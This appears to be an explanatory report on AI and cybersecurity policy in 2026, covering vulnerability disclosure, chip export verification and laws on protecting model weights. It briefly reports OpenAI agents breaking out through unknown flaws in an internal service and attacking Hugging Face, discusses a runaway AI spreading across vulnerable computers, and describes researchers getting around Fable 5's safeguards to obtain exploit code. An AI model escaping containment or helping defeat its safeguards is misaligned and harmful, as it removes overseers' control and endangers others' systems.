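Security researchers usually wait 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing the details. If a patch appears sooner, they publish about 45 days after its release, to give users time to install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) presents Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this delay now offers less protection, because AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits. In an open-source project, the patch is a clue, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. If an attacker needs two days to turn a patch into an exploit, users who have not updated are exposed for the remaining 43 days of the delay.

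Overloaded maintainers may also give attackers more information about flaws. Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so attackers can read them as soon as the maintainers do.

A browser maker can send an update to millions of people at once, but a water utility may have to test a patch on its own equipment and stop a pump to install it. Some old equipment no longer receives patches, and a small utility may have no security staff and no money to hire any.

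Most of the help Anthropic has announced is credits for using its models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces $35 million in credits for open-source security, and mentions $4 million that the company had already donated directly to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but not for on-site work such as an engineer's visit to a pumping station.

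Operators can also isolate machines and limit access, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend, to reduce the damage from unpatched flaws. These measures are less thorough than removing a flaw, but they also work against flaws nobody has found yet.

### Rewriting old code

Developers can prevent whole classes of flaws by rewriting programs in a memory-safe language. In an older language such as C, a mistake can let a program write data outside the space set aside for it, which may allow an attacker to take control. Rust, a memory-safe language, rejects most such code before it runs. About two thirds of the flaws in Anthropic's public list of CVEs, the standard records for known vulnerabilities, are memory errors. That share may overstate how common memory errors are, because an AI system can easily confirm one that causes a crash.

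Many large programs used to take too long to rewrite. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of the Bun project from Zig, which is not memory-safe, to Rust in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, for about $120,000 in AI costs. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of that work.

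These projects belonged to software companies whose engineers could test the new program against the old one. The software in a power station may have few tests and depend on quirks that nobody has written down. The station's operator would also have to install a new program, which is riskier than installing a patch.

Rust does not rule out memory errors, because programmers can switch off its checks where they need to. Anthropic's list includes a memory error in Firecracker, Amazon's software for isolating programs from one another, which is written in Rust. A memory-safe language also does not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Mythos found such a mistake in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge a bank website's certificate.

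### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification can rule out some logic errors. Engineers write an exact specification, such as "never accept a certificate without a valid signature", then prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input. A small program checks each step of the proof, so people would not have to trust an AI system that wrote it, but they would still have to make sure the specification was right.

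Formal verification is rare because it takes so much work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved the correctness of seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI systems that can prove new theorems should reduce this work, making formal verification more practical for small, critical components such as kernels and encryption libraries. Whole power stations or hospital networks would be much harder to verify, partly because nobody has a complete specification of how they should behave.

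A correct program can also implement a weak design. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

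No organisation had deployed the HAWK signature scheme, so nobody had to install a patch for its weakness. An equally serious weakness in a scheme already built into billions of devices would have taken years to remove. AI therefore helps defenders most when they can use it to find weaknesses before a system is released.

### How large a jump was Mythos?

Public tests support Anthropic's warning about Mythos more strongly on exploiting flaws than on finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

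The two models had seemed closer because some testers used an early version of Mythos and both models scored near the maximum on several older tests. Newer tests left more room for the released version of Mythos to score higher than the other model.

Epoch AI had no comparable tests of models' ability to find flaws, so it counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. In April the count was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. The rise could mean that Mythos was much better at finding flaws, or that organisations had suddenly spent far more on looking for them. There is some evidence that older models could have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already searched.

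Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it produced fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws to fix first. That could still save a lot of work, since people have to check the findings. Schneier went further and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Simulated attacks also have limits as evidence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. But Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, notes that AISI could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

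### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Rescorla's July 2026 draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Attackers need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to write a patch, test it and persuade people to install it. Open-weight models are already good enough for many attacks. Epoch AI's review suggests that recent models have improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. If so, that also helps attackers exploit flaws that are public but not yet patched.

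Anthropic agrees the transition is dangerous but hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage. Developers can scan code before they release it, as Joshua Saxe also argues, and a single patch can protect everyone who installs it.

Much depends on how many flaws are left to find. If programs contain a limited number, defenders could eventually remove most of them. The overlap between separate searches provides a rough estimate of the total. Suppose two teams search a program independently, each finds 100 flaws, and 50 of those were found by both. The program probably contains about 200 findable flaws (100 × 100 / 50). If both teams had found only five of the same flaws, the estimate would be 2,000.

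VulnCheck counts about 1,650 duplicates among Anthropic's findings and presents them as a failure because other people had found those flaws first. Many duplicates would be a hopeful sign that the supply of flaws is limited. But attackers with similar tools could find the same flaws, so defenders would have to hurry. The count is too rough to estimate how many flaws remain, since different teams often look in the same places and Claude may sometimes have reported the same flaw twice. Developers also keep adding new code, much of which AI now writes.

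VulnCheck tracked 442 software flaws (CVEs) credited to Anthropic and found evidence of real attacks on only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful programme would also lead to few attacks, because it aims to fix flaws before attackers use them. The figure also omits flaws that attackers found themselves.

Both sides could be right about different computers. Defenders may already have the advantage in browsers and large cloud services, whose owners have skilled staff and can update them quickly. Attackers may keep the advantage for many years against old industrial equipment and small organisations. The average time companies take to patch their software would not show this difference.

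### Who gets the strongest models first?

OpenAI at first presented its programme as more open than Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), published a week after the Mythos announcement, quotes OpenAI's Fouad Matin as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted users models that refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should be broad but should grow with trust and safeguards.

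The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. In May, OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). In September, it limited the strongest hacking abilities of its next model, Astra, to a small group of testers. Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", OpenAI's threshold for the most dangerous hacking abilities (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026). During testing, it had found two zero-days and used them together. OpenAI admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. In November, it announced GPT-6 Cyber for finding and patching flaws, with stricter protection against misuse (Johnson, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, 2026).

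Ordinary safeguards hinder defenders because the same request can serve attack or defence. Someone who asks a model to prove that a flaw is exploitable might want to fix it or use it to break in. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models often refuse defenders' requests. A criminal with an open-weight model faces no such refusals, though the model may be weaker.

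Approved users can also lose access. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* describes researchers who said in August that OpenAI's programme had revoked theirs. OpenAI was tightening its safeguards after the July break-outs and had paused some training. A company may have good reasons to withdraw access during an emergency, but defenders who rely on one model would lose it when attacks might be increasing.

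Anthropic has tried to reduce this conflict by giving customers a model's results without letting them use the model directly. Since August, Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but customers can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This should make misuse harder, though a dishonest customer might still submit an open-source program that other people rely on, then use a different model to exploit the flaws Mythos finds.

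### Preventing disasters and preventing extinction

Hardening ordinary systems mainly lowers the risk of disasters short of extinction. A water company that repairs its controllers makes its customers safer even if other companies do nothing. The benefit grows as more organisations improve their security.

It is much harder to keep a runaway AI system from finding any computer to use. Suppose a million computers could run copies of it, and better security cuts the share that are vulnerable from 5% to 0.5%. The average owner's risk falls by 90%, but 5,000 vulnerable computers remain. If the AI needs only 100, hardening may slow it down without stopping it.

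The largest models, however, need sets of linked AI chips, most of which are in large data centres. Protecting the few companies that run those data centres could therefore do more to contain a frontier model than protecting the same number of ordinary businesses. Smaller models would be harder to contain, since some can run on a single chip.

Better software security would also make it harder to steal or release dangerous AI. AI companies use many of the same operating systems and open-source components as everyone else. Besides the error in Firecracker, Anthropic's list includes flaws in the core of Linux and in runc, another tool for isolating programs. Developers can use such tools to confine AI agents. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in an internal service before they attacked Hugging Face. Repairing isolation software could help prevent an escape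 if the developer installs the patch and has not given the agent another way out.

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners largely by how much harm an attack on their software could do, which is a sensible way to prevent large disasters. A programme to prevent extinction would give more weight to data-centre operators, makers of isolation software, and laboratories that could produce dangerous pathogens, even if some of them had few customers.

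## Why do some proposals guard the chips as well as the models?

Training a frontier model requires AI chips, and a thief needs them to run a stolen one. Tracking advanced chips and controlling who gets them, known as compute security, could therefore limit the damage after a theft. It could also help with open-weight models, whose published weights can't be secured. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model, but only "at the right chokepoints".

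Chips are easier to track than weights because a chip is a physical object with a serial number and can only be in one place. Few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and factories in Taiwan make them with machines from a handful of suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which gave the states that controlled it a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They consider adding location checks to chips a fairly manageable technical problem, but think it is much harder to enforce export controls and confirm that owners have scrapped old chips.

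Unlike enriched uranium, AI chips have many harmless uses. Guarding chips also does little to stop someone who needs to run only one copy of a model, for instance to ask it how to make a pathogen.

### Counting chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that could be ready within about a year. The simplest is to pick a random sample of chips and follow each one through contracts, shipping records and warehouse logs to its data centre. The paper rates this check's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents and Nvidia's chips often pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. Sellers can also check whether buyers have hidden owners, but this only helps before the sale.

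Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the records, but even this can fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers had already shipped the real servers, so they showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of visitors and staff and make sure the machines work.

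A cheaper method is to demand that the owner send specific chips, chosen at random, to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and send them back. Suppose a buyer has secretly passed on 10% of its chips. If the government asks for 30, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year.

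### Checking location by signal delay

A chip's location can also be checked from a distance, in three steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that is unique to it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. If a chip's reply reaches a server after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or mainland China. The chip is probably less than 1,000 kilometres away, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre.

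A slow reply proves much less, because a delay of 40 milliseconds could come from a chip 6,000 kilometres away or from one next door with a congested connection. The method can confirm that a chip is close to a landmark, but it can't prove that the chip is somewhere forbidden. Landmarks therefore have to be near where chips are supposed to be.

Measurements from several landmarks can give a more exact position, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, though indirect internet routes make the estimate less accurate. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a study of how to locate rented cloud machines, reports a best result of about 22 kilometres, while an older method had a median error of 166 kilometres. Researchers at Georgetown University put the best accuracy for chips at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification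 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it over the internet.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. But smugglers could take over a landmark. They could also use an unusually fast private line to make a chip seem closer than it is, if the method estimates distance from typical internet speeds instead of using the strict limit set by the speed of light. A chip also can't respond while it is in a box, so the method would miss a theft from a warehouse until the chip failed to appear.

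### Tamper-resistant and reporting chips

Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use a computer in Singapore to answer location checks for a chip in China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes pairing AI chips with a secure processor and physical protection against tampering, which would make the key much harder to steal. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores recognising individual chips by a fingerprint. Today's protection is weaker. The H100 appears to stop its owner from reinstalling old, less secure firmware, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that this is probably not secure enough and that new chips may be needed.

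Chips could also record how they are used. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that they occasionally save a short code calculated from the model weights in their memory. An inspector would later collect codes from a sample of chips and ask the owner for records of the training runs that produced them. A code that matched no declared run would suggest a secret one. The codes would not reveal the weights. A large run would be hard to hide because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

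| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sales records, checks on buyers, inspections | In use |
| Location checks by signal delay | In use on some Nvidia chips |
| Random return requests | Proposed, but need no new technology |
| Audits of how much computing power cloud companies give each customer | Proposed for export controls |
| Tamper-resistant parts | Limited protection in current chips, stronger designs proposed |
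| Chips that report what they have been used for | Proposed |

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips. It locates them using data from servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the software, but it gave no start date.

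### How many chips are smuggled?

Nobody has published a reliable total for chip smuggling. The largest figure in a recent case comes from the Super Micro indictment. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Chinese-language article by the Russian state news agency, puts the American servers and AI technology allegedly diverted to China at $2.5 billion. At an assumed price of $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be about 50,000 chips. Developers train leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a single smuggling operation could supply a serious AI project if they all reached the same buyer.

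The charges are unproven, and one case is little evidence of how much smuggling there is overall. But smuggling does happen. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Overseas data centres now need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million "points" of processing performance, and those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. If these are the points that American export rules have used since 2023, an H100 has about 15,800, so the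 limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

### Three bills in Congress

American law does not yet require chips to have location checks, but Congress is considering three related bills:

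- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

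The text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, includes measures from all three (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House had not yet voted on it when Shepardson and Freifeld wrote *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably become law in some form.

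The Chip Security Act may still allow weak checks. In March, a House committee unanimously passed a version that gave the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism". The department could choose periodic audits instead of signal-delay checks. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. But the wording doesn't forbid surprise visits, so much would depend on how the department used its powers.

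### Verifying an agreed slowdown

If governments agreed to slow AI development, each would want to know that the others were not secretly continuing. To check, they would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they are used for. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export controls could be a way to test the tools needed for this.

The count of chips would have to be very accurate. Suppose factory records show that the world has 10 million advanced chips, and governments have declared data centres containing 99% of them. The missing 1% is 100,000 chips, enough to train a leading model if one project obtained them all. Inspectors who visited only declared sites would never find them. International nuclear inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the late 1980s and early 1990s because they relied heavily on visits to known facilities. They later began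 to use a much wider range of information about each country.

Location checks also can't show whether a declared data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To find out, inspectors would need reports from the chips or detailed access to the owner's records.

Trust is harder to establish in an agreement between rivals than in export control. The United States can rely on Nvidia's software and landmark servers because it has legal power over Nvidia, but China has no such power. China also makes its own chips, which Nvidia's tools do not cover. A treaty would probably need landmark servers run by both sides and hardware that each could inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates location tracking by signal delay as highly feasible within two to four years, but that estimate covers only the technology, and negotiations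 could take longer.

### Surveillance and new weaknesses

Location checks give a chip company, and perhaps a foreign government, information about the company's customers. One answer is to collect as little as possible. A tamper-resistant chip could measure its own position and report only that it was "in an allowable area", or it could delay its replies so that they confirm only the country. Both reduce the surveillance but don't end it, because the customer still has to trust the chip's designer.

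Any remote-control feature could also help an attacker. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. Checking a chip's location doesn't require a kill switch, so legislators can require location checks alone. But the software that responds to landmark servers could have flaws. Remote checks also conflict with proposals to isolate the most valuable models, because a chip in an enclave with no internet connection can't respond to a server in another city. Its owner would need a landmark server inside the building or visits from inspectors.

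### Lost sales and chips already sold

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own software makes the association's objection harder to defend for new chips.

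The cost to sales is less clear. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for honest buyers, though he would adopt Nvidia's software if it helped those buyers get approval. Three security companies told Congress that reliable checks would increase sales by speeding up export approvals, but these companies make location technology and would profit from the bill. Beijing called the chip measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Stricter controls could encourage Chinese buyers to switch to domestic chips, over which the United States has less influence.

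New rules would have the least effect on chips that smugglers already have. Nvidia's signed location reports work only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, and a smuggler has no reason to install an update on older chips. Investigators can notice that a chip has stopped responding only if someone registered it and its owner had a duty to respond. These chips could also last for years. If they failed at the 0.45% annual rate in the study of 1,056 chips, about 98% would still work after four years, though they may fail faster without the manufacturer's support.

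## What do governments require, and what are they asked to do?

US federal law restricts who may buy advanced AI chips but has few rules on how companies must protect the models they train with them. The European Union and California have gone further, though neither requires companies to be able to keep out the most capable national governments. Most proposals for achieving that level of security depend on the US government's help.

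### Why companies may spend too little

AI companies already have good reasons to protect models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but Nevo gives two reasons why they may still spend less on security than the public would want. First, a company pays for its own security but suffers only part of the harm from a break-in. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model to use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not change. Second, a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

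Suppose a theft would cost a company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a $300 million security programme would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 10%. (These figures are invented.) The programme would save the company $200 million on average, which is less than it costs, but it would save the company and everyone else a combined $2.2 billion on average.

A company can't lose more than it owns, so even a disaster that killed everyone would cost it no more financially than bankruptcy. Its executives would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but they may think the risk is small or expect a competitor to cause the disaster anyway.

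The two problems have different remedies. Fines or liability can make a company take other people's losses into account, and a rule that applies to every competitor can remove the disadvantage of spending more on security.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they depend on. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It covers foreign companies that offer such models in the EU.

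The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Signatories set a security goal that states which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. An earlier draft specified RAND's SL3. The final code instead lists measures such as a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, background checks and outside security reviews, and lets companies substitute equally effective ones.

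These duties end when a company publishes a model's weights. They also don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard may not satisfy the European code. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, but the code lists insider threats without that exception. Whether the standard is sufficient depends partly on how strictly the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, interprets the code.

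### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fines of up to $1 million per violation (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering.

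SB 53 doesn't say how good that protection must be. A company that promised to stop only amateur attackers could comply by keeping its promise, and it could later weaken the promise if it published the change and its reasons. A start-up with rich investors and few sales could also train a frontier model without having to publish a framework, because it would fall below the revenue threshold.

Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a frontier model and no one was hurt, this part of the law would not require the company to report it.

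New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Mills reports that Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires outside audits.

Congress may suspend such state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would do so for three years. In exchange, the federal government would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

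### Federal orders and defence law

The American defence act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to write security requirements for its AI suppliers, covering insider threats, supply chains, tampering and theft, and to put them into contracts. It also directs the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft. The contract rules can bind only companies that seek contracts with the department, and the playbook is advice.

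Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending computers outside AI companies. Donald Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It orders faster protection of government systems and creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

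The order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence.

One stated aim of the order is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the order sets no standard for how AI companies secure their model weights. It mentions insider risk only as something to control when developers give the government access to their models.

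| Law or order | Who must comply | Security duty | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Adequate" protection | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework and follow it | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
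| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 | New York's attorney general and the new office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Defence act, 2026 | Suppliers of AI to the military | Standards written into contracts | Department of Defense | None specific to AI security |
| Executive Order 14409 | No company | None for model weights | Nobody | None |

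In the earlier example, better security would cost the company $100 million more than it saved, so only a large fine would make it worth buying. If every theft led to a $1 million fine, the programme would save the company only another $100,000 on average. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, which would add $150 million to the programme's value and justify buying it. But large fines also need inspections, because if regulators noticed only half of all thefts, the added value would fall to $75 million and the company would again save money by not buying the programme.

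### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom relies mainly on voluntary measures for frontier models. Its government published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, with 13 principles that developers and operators may choose to follow. AISI tests frontier models by agreement with the companies.

China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, mainly cover the content those services produce and their training data. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to protect their networks according to how much damage a failure would do. The law's article on AI, which took effect in January 2026, promises stronger risk monitoring and security supervision but sets no standard for protecting model weights.

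### The directive against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government got a frontier model taken offline within hours, without using a law written for AI. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to selected Glasswing partners.

On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

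The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do the same. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers.

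The government disputed that it had acted carelessly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision was based on its "evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said no such review was required. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Neither the letter nor Kessler's testimony set out the government's evidence, so nobody outside the government can compare it with Anthropic's.

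The letter used a power that lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main weaknesses in its legal basis:

- The regulation it cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered almost all foreigners.
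- Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the weights or code.

The government could reply that customers can still copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't be enough, because export rules don't treat sharing a finished program as releasing its source code just because someone might reconstruct the code with a lot of work. The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights.

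More than 100 security experts and company leaders signed a letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the order. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports their argument that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. The order harmed defenders by taking Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had judged those models by the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

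The department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access the next day. In the meantime it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for testing, and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards.

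The directive restricted who could use the models. It didn't require Anthropic to protect the weights any better, so they were no harder to steal on 13 June than on 11 June. It probably affected security mainly by changing Anthropic's dealings with the government, since the company learned that the government could shut down its best product in an afternoon.

### Voluntary promises backed by a threat

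Ami Bera, a Democratic member of the House, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

In late June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review, while OpenAI and Google were already submitting theirs, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The administration finalised the testing rules in August but had not published them by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). They were still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

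Secret rules are a poor way to correct the incentive problem. A company deciding how much to spend on security needs to know what its competitors must do, and the public can't tell whether companies have met a standard it hasn't seen.

Six companies made a more public promise at a White House meeting in late September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to independent audits and "robust internal controls". The promise is only morally binding, so a company that breaks it pays no fine. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if companies cooperate with the government and others.

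### Proposals for binding rules

*Safety standards.* Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Consumer Reports and others in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. They want the government to set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits, without overriding stronger state laws. They write that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", which makes the letter one of the few broad appeals of 2026 to connect binding rules with extinction. They ask for general safety standards and don't specify how well companies must protect their model weights.

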